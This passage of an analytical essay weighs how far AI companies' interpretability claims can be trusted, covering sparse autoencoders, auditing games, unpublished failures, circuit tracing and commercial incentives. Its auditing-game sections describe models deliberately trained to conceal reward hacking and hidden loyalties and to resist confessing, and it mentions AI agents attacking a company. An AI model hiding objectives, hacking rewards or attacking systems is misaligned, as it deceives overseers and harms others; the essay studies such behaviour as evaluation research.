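| 3. A cherry-picked proof of concept for a useful type of task | 80% | Yes | +0.20 |
| 4. Fine-tuning a model through its SAE features beats standard cheap methods | 20% | No | −0.20 |
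| 5. A model loses unforeseen harmful abilities when it runs through an SAE | 20% | No | −0.20 |
| 6. Finding and fixing a harmful behaviour that appeared in the SAE's training data | 25% | No | −0.25 |
| 7. Finding and fixing a new bug that did not appear there | 5% | No | −0.05 |
| 8. Using an SAE to detect anomalies without having seen examples of them | 15% | No | −0.15 |
| 9. Training a model to withstand disturbances to its SAE features | 10% | No | −0.10 |
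| 10. Making arbitrary edits that nobody chose by looking at the features first | 5% | No | −0.05 |

Under Casper's rule, a prediction with probability p adds 1 − p to the score if it comes true and subtracts p if it doesn't. The total was −0.74, and he wrote that the paper had underperformed his expectations.

Casper's scoring rule amounts to counting the predictions that came true and subtracting the number he expected. Anthropic did three of the ten things on his list and he expected 3.74, so the paper scored −0.74. That score doesn't mean very much as a grade for the paper, because the shortfall is small and could easily be bad luck. If the ten events are independent, Casper's probabilities gave about a one-in-three chance that none of the other seven would happen. He also gave every event that happened a probability above 50 percent and every event that didn't a probability below it.

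Casper said in advance that the first three items on the list wouldn't show that SAEs could compete with other techniques, and that he thought evidence that they could was less likely to appear. He was also nearly certain of seeing hand-picked edits. Suppose a reader shared his 95 percent confidence in seeing them and gave SAEs a 20 percent chance of being practically useful. Even if useful SAEs would always lead to such a demonstration, useless ones would lead to it about 94 percent of the time. Seeing the demonstration would therefore multiply the odds that SAEs are useful by at most 1.07, about as little as seeing the best of 50 attempts.

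The Manifold question was whether researchers would publicly accomplish at least eight of the ten within about a year, on a model roughly as capable as Claude 3 Sonnet. It resolved to "no" in June 2025. Since the first three were already done, "yes" required five of the remaining seven, including at least three of the five that Casper regarded as real interpretability (he had said that items 4 and 5 wouldn't count even if they worked). The question's creator presumed that this hadn't happened and invited anyone who disagreed to make a case before the question closed. As many as four of the remaining seven could still have succeeded, so the outcome is evidence against rapid progress but doesn't rule out slower progress.

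### Two objections to the steering examples

Another commenter asked Casper whether the steering examples weren't already a practical task. Casper objected that the team had chosen its edits under a streetlight, meaning that it had looked for features first and then made whatever edits those features allowed. He wanted to see the order reversed. Researchers would start from a fixed list of changes, for example a random sample from an existing paper on model editing, and then try to make each one with an SAE. He also objected that the paper had no proper baseline, although researchers already had many ways to change a model's behaviour. (In the same post he worried about safety washing, which is a separate charge about motives.)

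An existence proof doesn't need a random sample, so the streetlight objection doesn't undermine what Templeton and colleagues claimed. They wrote that their first examples were meant only to show that interpretable features exist, and that the work as a whole didn't show any feature to be useful for safety. But Casper was asking whether someone who needs a particular change can rely on an SAE to produce it. Anthropic's bias test, five months later, partly addressed that question, since the researchers chose a topic and then measured all 29 features on the same tests.

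A commenter also pointed out that independent researchers could run some of the experiments Casper wanted, but not the scaling experiment. SAEs might well have failed on a model the size of Claude 3 Sonnet, and only Anthropic could find out. This is a good reason to value the paper, but a weaker defence of the missing baseline, because outsiders couldn't run that comparison on Claude 3 Sonnet either. Casper granted that a fair comparison would be hard to design, because an SAE takes a great deal of computing to train before it can be used for any edits.

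### Auditing games

An auditing game deals with the streetlight problem by having one group train a model to have a secret flaw and other groups try to find it without knowing what it is. Samuel Marks and colleagues, mostly at Anthropic, ran one in 2025. They trained a model to have an objective involving reward hacking, which means earning high marks in training by exploiting errors in the scoring, and to conceal that objective. Three of the four blinded teams found it (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, *AuditBench*, 2026).

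In the Claude 3 Sonnet paper, the same people picked the concept, found the feature and judged whether the steered text matched it. In an auditing game, someone else sets the answer beforehand, so the auditors can't swap a difficult flaw for an easier one or count a vague result as a success. Readers also see the failures, because they know four teams played.

Three successes out of four are still weak evidence for a claim about interpretability. All four teams investigated the same model, so if its objective happened to be easy to find, every team benefited. The game also involved techniques that use only text, such as having the model write the user's next message instead of its own reply, and these may have helped a successful team more than anything it read in the activations. Nobody can repeat the game with the same people once they know the answer.

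Later in 2025, Anthropic researchers avoided that last problem by replacing the human teams with AI agents, though they used the same model. Sheshadri and colleagues, several of whom work at Anthropic, then extended the approach to many models. They chose 14 behaviours, such as flattery, secret loyalty to Russia's geopolitical interests and opposition to AI regulation. They trained each behaviour into the open-weight model Llama 3.3 70B, using either sample conversations or documents describing the behaviour, and then applied one of two kinds of further training to stop the model from confessing. They released all 56 resulting models.

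An investigator agent built on Claude Haiku 4.5 questioned each model and then made ten guesses, any of which could count as a success. It made 16 attempts per model with each set of tools. With ordinary chat alone, it succeeded 35.5 percent of the time. The best tools combined black-box methods, which need no access to activations, with a second model that wrote a wide range of prompts, and they raised the success rate to between 51.6 and 58 percent. White-box tools, which read or change the activations, helped somewhat on the models that were easiest to audit but slightly reduced success on those trained most strongly against confessing. SAEs gave little benefit on any type of model, and steering towards honesty cut the success rate to 22.3 percent.

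The same paper contains an example that could have been a showcase on its own. On one model with a hidden bias against AI regulation, the agent found the behaviour in 1 of 16 attempts with chat alone and in 8 of 16 with SAEs. The SAE had turned up features about AI governance and criticism of government, which the agent then followed up. But Sheshadri and colleagues also report that two of the black-box tools found it in 15 of 16. The model was one of the twelve they had set aside for developing their tools, so it was not a fresh test. A company that published only the increase from 1 to 8 would have told the truth but misled readers about how useful SAEs are for this job.

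### Behaviours that somebody planted

The designers of a game still choose what to hide and how to hide it. Sheshadri and colleagues acknowledge that such narrow training alters a small and readable part of a model, which may make a planted behaviour easier to find than one that developed on its own. Their results also depended heavily on how the behaviour was planted. Averaged across tools, the agent succeeded 51.3 percent of the time on the easiest type of model and 22.2 percent on the hardest. A team that built its game around one type could get a flattering result without intending to.

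*How to train your model organism* (2026) reports a related finding about models with planted biases. Some of these models openly used the bias in their written reasoning, and black-box audits succeeded more often on models that did so more often (correlation 0.79). A high score in such a game may therefore reflect how openly the model reveals its bias as much as how good the auditor is.

In *Would this change your answer?*, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) studied behaviours that nobody had planted. Their automated system ran models on prompts drawn mostly from real conversations, looked for odd responses, and edited the prompts to find out what caused them. In one case, Google's Gemma 3 27B misstated the range of a short random-number function in 26 of 30 attempts. When the system renamed the function's inputs from "max" and "min" to "a" and "b", the model made the mistake once in 30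 attempts.

The researchers then showed another AI agent the original exchange and a proposed edit, and asked it to predict whether the edit would change the behaviour. Some agents could consult one of three tools that read activations, including SAEs. All three kinds of tool had helped in earlier auditing games, but none improved these predictions. The result held on two target models and with agents from three companies, and it did not change after Claude Fable 5 spent a night trying to find better settings for the tools. The tools' output usually mentioned both the relevant concept and the behaviour, but almost never indicated that one caused the other.

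This negative result needs little discount for self-interest. All the authors work at Anthropic or in its fellowship programme, Karvonen helped to develop one of the tools that failed, and Marks, who led the 2025 auditing game, is a co-author. But the result has limits. Karvonen and colleagues excluded steering, because an agent that could intervene on the model could more or less run the experiment it was supposed to predict. And a tool that doesn't help predict the effect of a prompt edit might still give an auditor the first hint of a hidden objective, as the SAE did with AI regulation.

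## Negative results, withheld and published

Karvonen and colleagues reported that their own tools had failed, but outsiders can't tell how many similar failures companies never reported. If researchers publish their successes but not their failures, anyone who reads only the published work will overestimate how often a method succeeds. This is called the file drawer problem, and it can happen without anyone trying to hide anything.

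Researchers usually enter a clinical trial in a public register before it begins, so anyone can later check which trials never had their results reported. Interpretability researchers rarely register experiments in advance, so outsiders have no similar record to check for unreported results.

### Four ways to miss a failure

A team may never write up a negative result, which is the file drawer problem in the strict sense. Outsiders then learn of the result only if someone mentions it later. Opinions can also stay private. In a public exchange in 2025, Marks said he should write more about which uses of interpretability look promising, instead of leaving his thoughts in "cranky google doc comments and slack messages".

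A team may also share a result only informally. In an early progress update, Google DeepMind's interpretability team published work that didn't yet meet its "bar for a paper". The team had tested "ghost grads", a training technique that Anthropic had proposed for reducing the number of dead features in an SAE. It did worse than the older method of resetting those features, and became competitive only after the DeepMind team modified it. Someone who reads only formal papers could easily miss this result.

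Researchers who report a failure in a paper's limitations section, next to the claim it qualifies, have disclosed it. If the public never hears of it, whoever summarised the paper is at fault.

Finally, a company may drop a project without explanation and stop publishing papers on the technique. The technique may have failed, but its main researcher may also have changed jobs, or the team may have found a better project. As with a missing baseline comparison, the silence is stronger evidence of failure when outsiders had good reason to expect further results.

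Anyone can read the negative results that AI companies share informally or report in limitations sections. The claim that they also keep whole failures private is mostly an inference from their freedom to choose what to publish. This is very plausible, since no research group writes up everything it tries. But readers can't use it to estimate how many failures go unpublished, and any specific ratio, such as nine failures for every success, would be made up.

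### DeepMind's test of sparse autoencoders

In 2025, several months before Google DeepMind's team announced its turn to more practical problems, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues published a long post about a failure of SAEs, the team's own favoured method. The team had put a lot of work into SAEs and had released a public set of them, Gemma Scope, for Google's open-weight Gemma 2 models.

Nobody has a list of the true concepts inside a language model to check an SAE against. The team reasoned that if SAEs were going to help with ambitious goals such as detecting deception, they should already make something new possible. They looked for a task that a person could describe without mentioning interpretability, so that success wouldn't depend on whether someone finds a feature's label convincing, and SAEs could be compared with ordinary methods. The team also wanted a task that other people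 cared about and on which SAEs might have an edge. This makes the result more informative, since critics could easily have picked a task that didn't suit SAEs.

The team chose to detect whether a user's prompt asks for something harmful. The hard part was doing so out of distribution, meaning on prompts that differ systematically from those used in training. The team used the chat version of Gemma 2 9B, with 4,046 training examples, 1,014 validation examples of the same kind, and 3,850 out-of-distribution examples from other datasets. Some harmful requests included text meant to get past the model's refusals, and some harmless ones contained alarming text but asked for something innocent, such as a word count. The out-of-distribution set used disguises that did not appear in training.

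The baseline was a dense linear probe, which can use every number in a layer's activations. The SAE probes could use only one feature or a few. The team expected this restriction to help on unfamiliar prompts, because a dense probe can pick up incidental patterns in the training data, while an SAE probe might have to rely on the concepts that matter.

The SAE probes did worse than the dense probe, which takes less compute, on a task where the team had expected them to do well. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 means that every harmful prompt scores above every harmless one, the dense probe scored 1.0 on familiar data and about 0.999 out of distribution. A probe with a single SAE feature couldn't fit the training examples. With around 20 features, the SAE probes handled familiar data well but did distinctly worse than the dense probe on the unfamiliar set, although probes with five or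 more features closed most of the gap.

The team suspected that the comparison was unfair, because they had not trained the Gemma Scope SAEs on the model's own chat replies. They trained new SAEs on chat data and, separately, fine-tuned the old ones on it. Both approaches helped by similar amounts, but fine-tuning closed only about half the gap to the dense probes. The SAEs were evidently discarding some of the relevant information. Out of distribution, linear probes trained on the SAEs' reconstructions of the activations scored about 0.05 lower than probes trained on the original activations, or 0.04 lower with the fine-tuned SAEs.

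SAEs did help with one thing, which was exposing a flaw in the data. In an early version of the experiment, one of the features that best separated harmful from harmless prompts seemed to respond to question marks. Only the harmless dataset contained questions, so a probe could score well by detecting punctuation. The team cleaned the data, which presumably helped the dense probe too and so tilted the later comparison slightly against SAEs. They doubted they would have noticed the problem with linear probes alone, though they also cited outside work that found similar flaws with simpler methods.

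The team decided to give fundamental research on SAEs a lower priority, at least for now. They kept SAEs as a tool for exploring puzzling behaviour and said they did not consider them useless. They also wrote that the probing results alone would not have justified the change. Other groups had reported failures at removing knowledge from models, at steering and at other kinds of probing. The few successes against proper baselines were mostly in niche settings.

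Marks, who works at Anthropic, disputed what the experiment had tested. He argued that even an SAE that split activations perfectly into human concepts might not produce probes that generalise better than dense ones. The DeepMind authors had partly conceded this, writing that in hindsight they were less sure why an ideal SAE should do better. Neel Nanda, a co-author, replied that detecting harmful intent is a task people care about, so losing to a linear probe counts against SAEs whatever the reason. Nanda's argument is stronger if the claim is that SAEs are useful. But Marks is right that the result is much weaker evidence about whether SAEs find concepts the model really uses.

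The post is a reason to discount this team's other reports somewhat less, because it shows that the team will publish a failure of a method it helped to promote. But it doesn't show what share of its failures the team publishes, and this one was probably easier to admit after other groups had reported similar results.

### Why it was not a paper

The authors called the post a list of snippets that they "didn't consider a good fit for turning into a paper", and the text still has two "TODO" notes where they meant to add cross-references.

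Formal venues do accept some negative results. *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues, 2025) covered a wide range of datasets and came to a largely negative conclusion about SAE probes, and a leading machine-learning conference published it. Two of the DeepMind authors, Rajamanoharan and Nanda, also co-wrote that paper. A failure on one task with one model, for reasons the researchers can't pin down, is harder to turn into a paper, because reviewers can always ask whether a better SAE or a different task would have worked.

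Negative results can also take longer to reach. *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing* says the team was repeatedly misled by promising early results for SAEs, which disappeared once it had worked hard to find a strong baseline. The team had already posted about the project, and the full paper's results were "substantially more negative". A team that stopped at those early results would have published a success in good faith. So the published record can lean towards positive results even if nobody withholds a finished one.

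Informal posts make failures easier to report, and without them some of DeepMind's results might never have appeared. But nobody has to review the posts before they are published. Google DeepMind asked readers of its earlier update to treat the contents like ideas from a colleague at a lab meeting, and expected some of them to be wrong. Readers therefore have less reason to worry about selective reporting in such posts, but more reason to worry about mistakes. The posts are also easy to overlook, so estimates of the field's failure rate based only on peer-reviewed papers will probably be too low.

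### A method that worked on a quarter of prompts

A company can also report how often a method fails when it publishes the method's successes. Anthropic did this in March 2025 for circuit tracing, a technique for mapping the steps of a model's computation on a single prompt.

Researchers first train a cross-layer transcoder, a relative of the SAE that imitates the model's neurons using features that are easier to interpret. The one for Claude 3.5 Haiku, then Anthropic's lightweight commercial model, had 30 million features. The researchers run a prompt, calculate how strongly the active features influence one another and the answer, remove the weak connections and group related features by hand. They call the resulting map an attribution graph. Because the graph describes the imitation rather than Claude itself, they test it by changing the corresponding activations in Claude.

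In one example, the team prompted Claude for the capital of the state containing Dallas. The graph showed one route from Dallas to Texas to Austin and another directly from Dallas to Austin. When the team replaced the Texas features with California features, Claude answered "Sacramento".

Near the start of *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) report that attribution graphs gave them "satisfying insight" for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. They call their examples success cases and "undoubtedly a biased sample", and add that even the successful graphs capture only a small fraction of what the model is doing.

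The Dallas case supports an existence claim, which the success rate barely affects. According to *ADAG* (2026), researchers have since found very similar circuitry in Llama 3.1 8B. Lindsey and colleagues also tried to run their validation experiments only after choosing which cases to study, and they fixed the feature labels before measuring the effects. If they kept to that order, they selected cases for their interesting graphs, not for passing the test, so the test results should be discounted less than the graphs.

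The one-in-four success rate matters much more for the claim that circuit tracing works in general. Anthropic's announcement describes studies of ten kinds of behaviour, all of them successful. At that rate, about 40 prompts would produce ten successes on average, with 30 failures left out. A reader who didn't know the rate, and who assumed that someone had picked ten prompts in advance, would conclude that the method nearly always works, because a method that works a quarter of the time would succeed on all ten only about once in a million tries.

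The rate is rough. The team chose the prompts and judged for itself what counted as satisfying, and it warned that the share was hard to quantify precisely. An outsider with longer or messier prompts might well do worse.

The method may succeed mainly where the model's computation is tidy, in which case the published examples would make Claude's reasoning look more orderly than it usually is, even if every example were correct. *A Polyphonic Conception of AI Understanding* (2026) draws on another of these cases, in which Claude picks the most useful question to ask a pregnant patient with severe abdominal pain. The graph suggests that Claude considered a diagnosis on the way, instead of just matching symptoms to a familiar phrase. This is good evidence that Claude can work this way, but it doesn't show how often it does.

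The consequences are most serious for safety testing. Suppose circuit tracing reveals a model's harmful reasoning on a quarter of the prompts where it occurs and never raises a false alarm. A clean result on one prompt would lower a 20 percent suspicion of harmful reasoning there only to about 16 percent. Ten clean results would be far stronger evidence if the failures were independent, since the chance of missing harmful reasoning on all ten prompts would be 0.75¹⁰, or about 6 percent, but a blind spot in the tool could easily affect all ten. Lindsey and colleagues similarly write that a failure to find problems would justify only a very modest update, and they warn against exaggerating the method's readiness for safety audits.

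### What reached the public

Anthropic's blog post for a general audience, *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025), came out on the same day and left out the success rate. It did caution that even on short, simple prompts the method "only captures a fraction of the total computation". That is true, but on most of the prompts the team tried, the method gave no answer that satisfied them. A reader of the blog post could conclude that it always gives a partial answer.

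None of six articles about the research mentions the figure of a quarter. Perrigo, in *How This Tool Could Decode AI's Inner Mysteries*, and VentureBeat's *Anthropic scientists expose how AI actually thinks* both quote the sentence about a fraction of the computation. Kahn (2025), in *Anthropic makes a breakthrough in opening AI's 'black box'*, gives the fullest list of drawbacks: the method is an approximation, it misses how the model shifts its attention between parts of the prompt, and even a short prompt takes an expert several hours to analyze. IBM's *Anthropic's microscope cracks open the AI black box* quotes an Anthropic engineer who says there is still much the team can't see, and TechSpot reports another researcher's remark that the findings are only the tip of the iceberg. *Ordinary LLMs Implicitly Take Reasoning Steps* mentions that the prompts were selected, but not how often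 the method worked on them.

Six articles are too few to measure press coverage in general. But most of these writers included limitations, and two used Anthropic's own wording, so they might have reported the success rate if the announcement had included it.

The same thing happened to the best-known finding. Given a first line about a man who saw a carrot and "had to grab it", Claude activated features for "rabbit" and "habit" before it began the second line. The team had set out to show that the model did not plan its rhymes, so they were not just finding what they expected. In the paper, they report finding features for planned words in about half of the poems they examined, and say that either the tool missed some or Claude doesn't always plan. Anthropic told the public that "Claude plans ahead". Five of the six articles describe the rhyming result, and none mentions the poems in which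 the team found no such features.

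## Recruiting, reputation and funding as incentives

Anthropic's interest in promoting its work may explain these omissions, but people who shorten a technical paper for the public also drop figures when nobody stands to gain. To show that an incentive distorted a report, a critic needs evidence that the incentive exists and that the report would have come out differently without it. For AI companies' interpretability work, there is plenty of evidence that the incentives exist but very little that they changed what was reported.

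### What a company can gain

Hiring is the easiest incentive to document. Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (April 2024), a collection of short research notes, begins with a job notice. The interpretability team had hired ten people in 2023 and had grown to 17, in a field with perhaps 50 full-time positions. A striking paper also advertises the team to nearly everyone who might apply, which could affect which results the team writes up. But the team is unusually frank in the same notes. It admits to setting one training value "in an unprincipled way". In a short essay on caloric, the imaginary fluid that scientists once used to explain heat, it warns that its own first theories will probably be wrong. Good researchers may prefer to join a team that writes this way, so recruiting may reward candour too. Nothing in the notes suggests that the need to hire changed a result.

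Investment is most visible at Goodfire, the start-up where Cammarata works. Goodfire's *Announcing Our $50M Series A to Advance AI Interpretability Research* lists Anthropic as an investor and quotes its chief executive, Dario Amodei, calling mechanistic interpretability one of the best bets for making models understandable. In February 2026 Goodfire raised another $150 million at a valuation of $1.25 billion. Its *Understanding, Learning From, and Designing AI* combines the funding news with research results, a pitch to customers and a call for job applicants. One result is that Goodfire used interpretability to halve a language model's hallucinations (false statements presented as fact). The text gives no figure for how much an ordinary training method would have reduced them.

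OpenAI later considered buying Goodfire for more than four times its February valuation, according to The Information's *OpenAI Explored $5 Billion–Plus Acquisition of Startup That Decodes How AI ‘Thinks’*. The Information also reports that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, was particularly interested in Cammarata's work during the talks. Goodfire's managers thought the company might be worth more in the long run if it stayed independent and had several AI developers as customers, according to *OpenAI 与 Goodfire 达成 AI 安全合作，此前曾探讨超 50 亿美元收购*, from the Chinese technology site IT之家. Striking research can evidently attract a very rich buyer, but none of these reports shows that the prospect of a sale affected Cammarata's count of interpretable neurons. He had been working on that question since his time at OpenAI in 2023.

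A company can also gain from being known as the responsible developer. After OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, in the summer of 2026, Anthropic promised to let independent evaluators work inside the company, and Altman promised that OpenAI would do the same, with "employee-like access". The programme OpenAI announced in November was much narrower. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety research group Nightingale, complained that no assessor could read the company's internal messages and that only two of the four organisations seemed free to talk to employees (*OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, Boise State Public Radio, 2026). OpenAI said it expected to deepen these relationships over time. What OpenAI first delivered fell short of a promise that had improved its reputation, but the shortfall concerns access,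 so it is only indirect evidence about the accuracy of research papers.

Interpretability results are also useful in arguments about regulation. Hyperdimensional's *On AI "Black Boxes"* quotes a US Senate roadmap which warns that "black box" systems may raise questions about whether companies are obeying existing laws. A company that could claim to understand its models could answer those questions more easily. But a company can also have the opposite incentive. Tech Policy Press' *The Black Box Myth* argues that Amodei uses the mystery of AI systems for myth-making. David Sacks, then the White House's adviser on AI, accused Anthropic of a "regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering", meaning that it was frightening people into rules that would suit it (quoted in 404 Media's *Anthropic Promises Trump Admin Its AI Is Not Woke*). His allegation is about motive and has no bearing on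 any particular experiment. If it were true, though, Anthropic might gain from making its models look less understood, and a reader who discounted its claims of progress on regulatory grounds would be correcting in the wrong direction.

A team's need to keep its budget is the hardest incentive to document, because managers settle budgets in private. Interpretability is certainly a small field beside the effort to make models more capable. *Do experts understand what's going on inside AIs?*, a page on If Anyone Builds It, the companion site to a book by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, guesses that in early 2025 it had about a thousandth as many people and a ten-thousandth of the money. A team in such a small field has a reason to favour projects that its managers will soon find useful. This probably distorts which projects survive, and a reader can't detect that by checking the ones that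 did. Budget pressure could explain Anthropic's turn towards work that could prove useful within 6 to 18 months, but Lindsey's stated reasons explain it equally well.

### The charge of safety washing

Casper made the most serious accusation about motive in his May 2024 post, where he also wrote that the Claude 3 Sonnet paper had fallen short of his predictions. He wrote that he had begun to wonder whether "safety washing" explained Anthropic's interpretability agenda better than practical safety work did. By "safety washing" he meant presenting research as safety work to win approval on social media, in the news and with government.

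His evidence was mostly about presentation. He thought the paper contained motte-and-bailey claims, which readers take in a bold sense and authors can defend in a modest one. One example was the statement that SAEs "produce interpretable features for large models". He also objected that the team had left out earlier research on how interpretability methods can create illusions, and that Anthropic did not take part in peer review, which normally catches such problems. He wrote that the company and its employees promoted each new result in much the same terms, and that Anthropic seemed to have orchestrated a New York Times article to appear alongside the paper. He granted that the article included helpful criticism.

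Anyone can check the wording and the omissions, and the press coverage is good evidence that Anthropic wanted attention. But a sincere team excited about an early result would want attention too. One commenter on the post defended eye-catching results because they build enthusiasm for the field, a motive that serves both the public and the company. Casper's better evidence was that Anthropic's team knew of the criticism but had still not shown its methods beating others on a practical task. A team that cares whether SAEs improve safety should eventually run that comparison, which a team that only wants to look responsible has little reason to do. Anthropic's steering test five months later found side effects and included a preliminary comparison with prompting, so it counts somewhat against the charge.

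### A policy memo that declared the problem solved

Casper also argued that the promotion had done harm outside the field. His main example was Andreessen Horowitz, a venture capital firm that invests in AI. The firm wrote in a 2023 submission to the US President, and later in one to the UK Parliament, that "recent advancements in the AI sector have resolved" the black-box problem and that this ensured the integrity of open-source models. The signatories included Yann LeCun, then head of AI research at Meta, and the programmer John Carmack.

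The claim was false. The journalist Garrison Lovely reports in *Lies and deception* that Google DeepMind's interpretability lead called it "massively against the scientific consensus". Martin Casado, a partner at the firm who had made the same claim at a US Senate forum, eventually conceded that it wasn't true. Carmack said he hadn't proofread the statement. *If Anyone Builds It* reports no known attempt by the firm or the signatories to correct the record with either government.

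Commenters told Casper it was unfair to blame Anthropic. One thought the company overstated how useful interpretability was, but noted that it had never called the problem solved. Chris Olah, an Anthropic co-founder and a pioneer of the field, had told the New York Times that many challenges remained, although he added that "the thing that seemed scariest no longer seems like a roadblock". In the paper, the team admitted it was unclear whether the method was getting at what they fundamentally cared about. Another commenter concluded that the investor had lied to governments and that nobody at Anthropic had misled the investor. Casper called these points basically fair, but he still thought such a misconception had to come from somewhere, and he expected sweeping statements in company papers to contribute to it.

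The dates weaken his argument. Lovely places the letter to President Biden in November 2023, six months before the Claude 3 Sonnet paper, so neither that paper nor its press coverage can have caused the error. Anthropic's October 2023 paper could have, but it described a tiny one-layer model, and nobody could reasonably infer from it that large models were no longer opaque. Andreessen Horowitz cited no particular research and had its own reason to make the claim, because it was arguing against regulation. The episode is the clearest case here of a false statement about interpretability that served the speaker's interest. It came from an investor, and a researcher at an AI company publicly contradicted it.

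### Research that arrives as a press release

The neuroscientist Erik Hoel made a broader complaint in 2026 about Anthropic's work on a "global workspace" in Claude. In *Anthropic runs like Wile E. Coyote into the brick wall*, a post in his newsletter The Intrinsic Perspective, he wrote that "the difference between press releases and research is getting thinner and thinner". He objected that the paper would probably never go through peer review, that it came with beautiful figures and a huge social media push, and that it was too long for outside experts to answer in time.

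Hoel also attacked the common argument that AI companies must be sincere when they say things that are bad for business. In his view, warnings about human extinction turned out to be very good for raising capital. Hints that Claude may be conscious could likewise attract talented staff and make customers attached to it. He accepts that such claims can be both honest and useful to the company. He is surely right, so a claim's commercial usefulness doesn't show bad faith.

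Hoel has a stake as well. He is starting Bicameral Labs to develop better theories of consciousness, and his article concludes that the field needs such an effort. He discloses this and apologises for the plug. Readers can judge his technical objections without considering his motives, just as they can with Anthropic's experiments, but his view of which problems matter most favours his own project. His complaint about format doesn't depend on anyone's motives, because a paper published without peer review has missed a check, although Anthropic partly made up for this by publishing outside commentaries.

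### What medicine has measured

In medicine, researchers have counted how often results favour whoever paid for them. *Epistemic Corruption, the Pharmaceutical Industry, and the Body of Medical Science* explains that they can do this because most clinical trial reports declare their funding and trials in the same area are often similar enough to combine. The best-known count is Cochrane's *Industry sponsorship and research outcome* (2017), a review of 75 papers that together compared more than 8,000 trials.

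| Outcome | Industry-sponsored studies relative to others (95% confidence interval) | Quality of the evidence, as graded in the review |
|---|---|---|
| Favourable results on whether the product works | 1.27 (1.17 to 1.37) | Moderate |
| Favourable overall conclusions | 1.34 (1.19 to 1.51) | Low |
| Favourable results on harms | 1.37 (0.64 to 2.93) | Very low |
| Conclusions that agree with the study's own results | 0.83 (0.70 to 0.98) | Not stated |

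Lisa Bero, the review's senior author, called the evidence of bias "definitive" in Medical Xpress' *Industry funding biases drug trial studies in favor of sponsors' products* (2017), a stronger description than her review's grades support. The finding on harms is too uncertain to use.

Standard checks for flawed methods did not explain the gap, and this is the most useful finding for interpretability. Sponsored studies were no worse at randomising patients or following them up, and they were better at blinding (keeping people from knowing who received which treatment). Bero and her co-authors note that a sponsor can also influence how researchers frame the question, design the study, analyse the data or describe the conclusions. A sponsor could run a careful trial of its product against a weak competitor, and an interpretability team could likewise test its method carefully against a weak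 baseline.

Other evidence is less mixed than it looks. *Industry Involvement and Transparency in the Most Cited Clinical Trials, 2019-2022* found that 92 percent of trials with only industry funding favoured the sponsor's product, against 80 percent of those with mixed funding. Both groups had some industry money, so the study can't show how either differs from independent research. A review of 67 infant-formula trials, *Association between funding source, methodological quality and research outcomes*, found no significant link between funding and conclusions. Yet 32 of its 40 industry trials were positive (80 percent), compared with 7 of the 11 with other declared funding (64 percent). The ratio of those two rates is about 1.26, almost the same as Cochrane's figure for favourable results. The review could easily have missed a real difference because one group had only 11 trials.

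Even a reliable ratio doesn't show how much to discount a sponsored result. Suppose half of all drugs work, and independent trials are favourable for 80 percent of the drugs that work and 20 percent of those that don't. Half of these trials are then favourable, and a favourable one multiplies the odds that the drug works by 4. If sponsored trials are favourable 1.27 times as often, their rate is 63.5 percent. Sponsors might reach that rate by testing better drugs, about 73 percent of which work. A favourable sponsored trial would then still multiply the odds by 4, and the odds before the trial would be higher. Sponsors might instead test the same mix of drugs but get favourable results for 47 percent of those that don't work, in which case a favourable trial would multiply the odds by only 1.7. The Cochrane review interprets the gap as bias, but the ratio alone is consistent with either explanation.

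In interpretability too, commercial interest may go with more favourable results even when the methods look sound. The lower agreement between results and conclusions is also a good reason to read an interpretability paper's measurements before its announcement.

The figure of 1.27 for drug studies does not carry over to interpretability. A drug's sales can depend on a single trial, while few customers choose Claude because researchers found a Golden Gate Bridge feature in it, so companies may be under less pressure to report good results. But clinical trials have public registers and regulators, so bias in interpretability may face fewer checks. The field also resembles basic science more than drug testing. *How Basic Scientists Help the Pharmaceutical Industry Market Drugs* says that less is known about industry funding of basic science, but calls the existing information "not reassuring".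 To get a comparable number for interpretability, someone would have to collect company and university tests of the same methods on open-weight models and count how often each group reported beating a baseline.

### Critics have incentives too, and false tools cost money

University researchers need grants, citations and jobs, and a paper showing that a company's celebrated method fails can help with all three. Public critics also gain from striking claims. Yudkowsky and Soares argue in their book that nobody should build superhuman AI, and their case looks stronger if nobody understands the AI that already exists. They write on their site that interpretability has provided less than a thousandth of the understanding that IBM's engineers had of Deep Blue, their chess program. They add that this "is not a calculated figure" but that they stand by it. A company would deserve ridicule for publishing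 a success rate on that basis. On the same page, they praise an independent lab's interpretability work, and they once urged a foundation to spend a billion dollars on the field, so self-interest doesn't explain everything they write.

Insiders sometimes acknowledge the problem. In an essay on interpretability, Amodei writes that his view of the field's history is "inevitably colored" by what he saw at Google, OpenAI and Anthropic.

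A better defence of the companies is that bad tools harm a developer that relies on them. Goodfire is one of four organisations in OpenAI's new assessment programme, and its researchers will analyse OpenAI's models during training. Their "primary audience" is OpenAI's own researchers, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. After a summer of security breaches, a tool that wrongly reported a model as safe could do OpenAI serious harm. OpenAI therefore has a strong reason to find out whether the tool works, but a much weaker reason to tell everyone else. It could know that a method fails on most models and still publish the cases where it succeeded. Continued use inside a company is thus better evidence for a method than an announcement, if outsiders can confirm that use.

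Companies have also published results against their interest, including DeepMind's finding that SAEs performed worse than a simpler probe. Admitting failure may build a valuable reputation for honesty. But an explanation that treats both good and bad news as marketing fits every possible report, so it can't help anyone tell a sound report from a distorted one.

### How far an incentive alone should move a reader

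An incentive matters most when the company discloses little about how it selected its results. In the earlier example, an impressive demonstration may have been a company's only attempt or the best of 50. A trusting reader who puts the chance of 50 attempts at 20 percent should multiply the odds that the method works by about 2.7. A suspicious reader who puts it at 80 percent should multiply them by 1.2. If both start out 20 percent confident that the method works, the trusting reader ends at about 40 percent and the suspicious reader at about 23 percent.

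Suspicion of motive matters here, but if the company shows convincingly that it made only one attempt, both readers should end at the same 71 percent. The incentive is a good reason to ask how many attempts there were and who picked the baseline, but not to conclude that the result is false, or to discount it again for the same worry once the company has answered those questions.

The terms of publication can matter more than the incentive, as OpenAI's four outside assessors show. Apollo Research, one of the four, has committed to two reports. OpenAI may ask it to remove confidential information but not to remove a finding "simply because a finding is unfavorable", according to terms quoted in TheZvi's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*. Goodfire plans to publish only some of its results as the work goes on, IT之家 reports. OpenAI wants good news from both, but a favourable result from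 Goodfire deserves the larger discount because an unfavourable one could more easily go unpublished.

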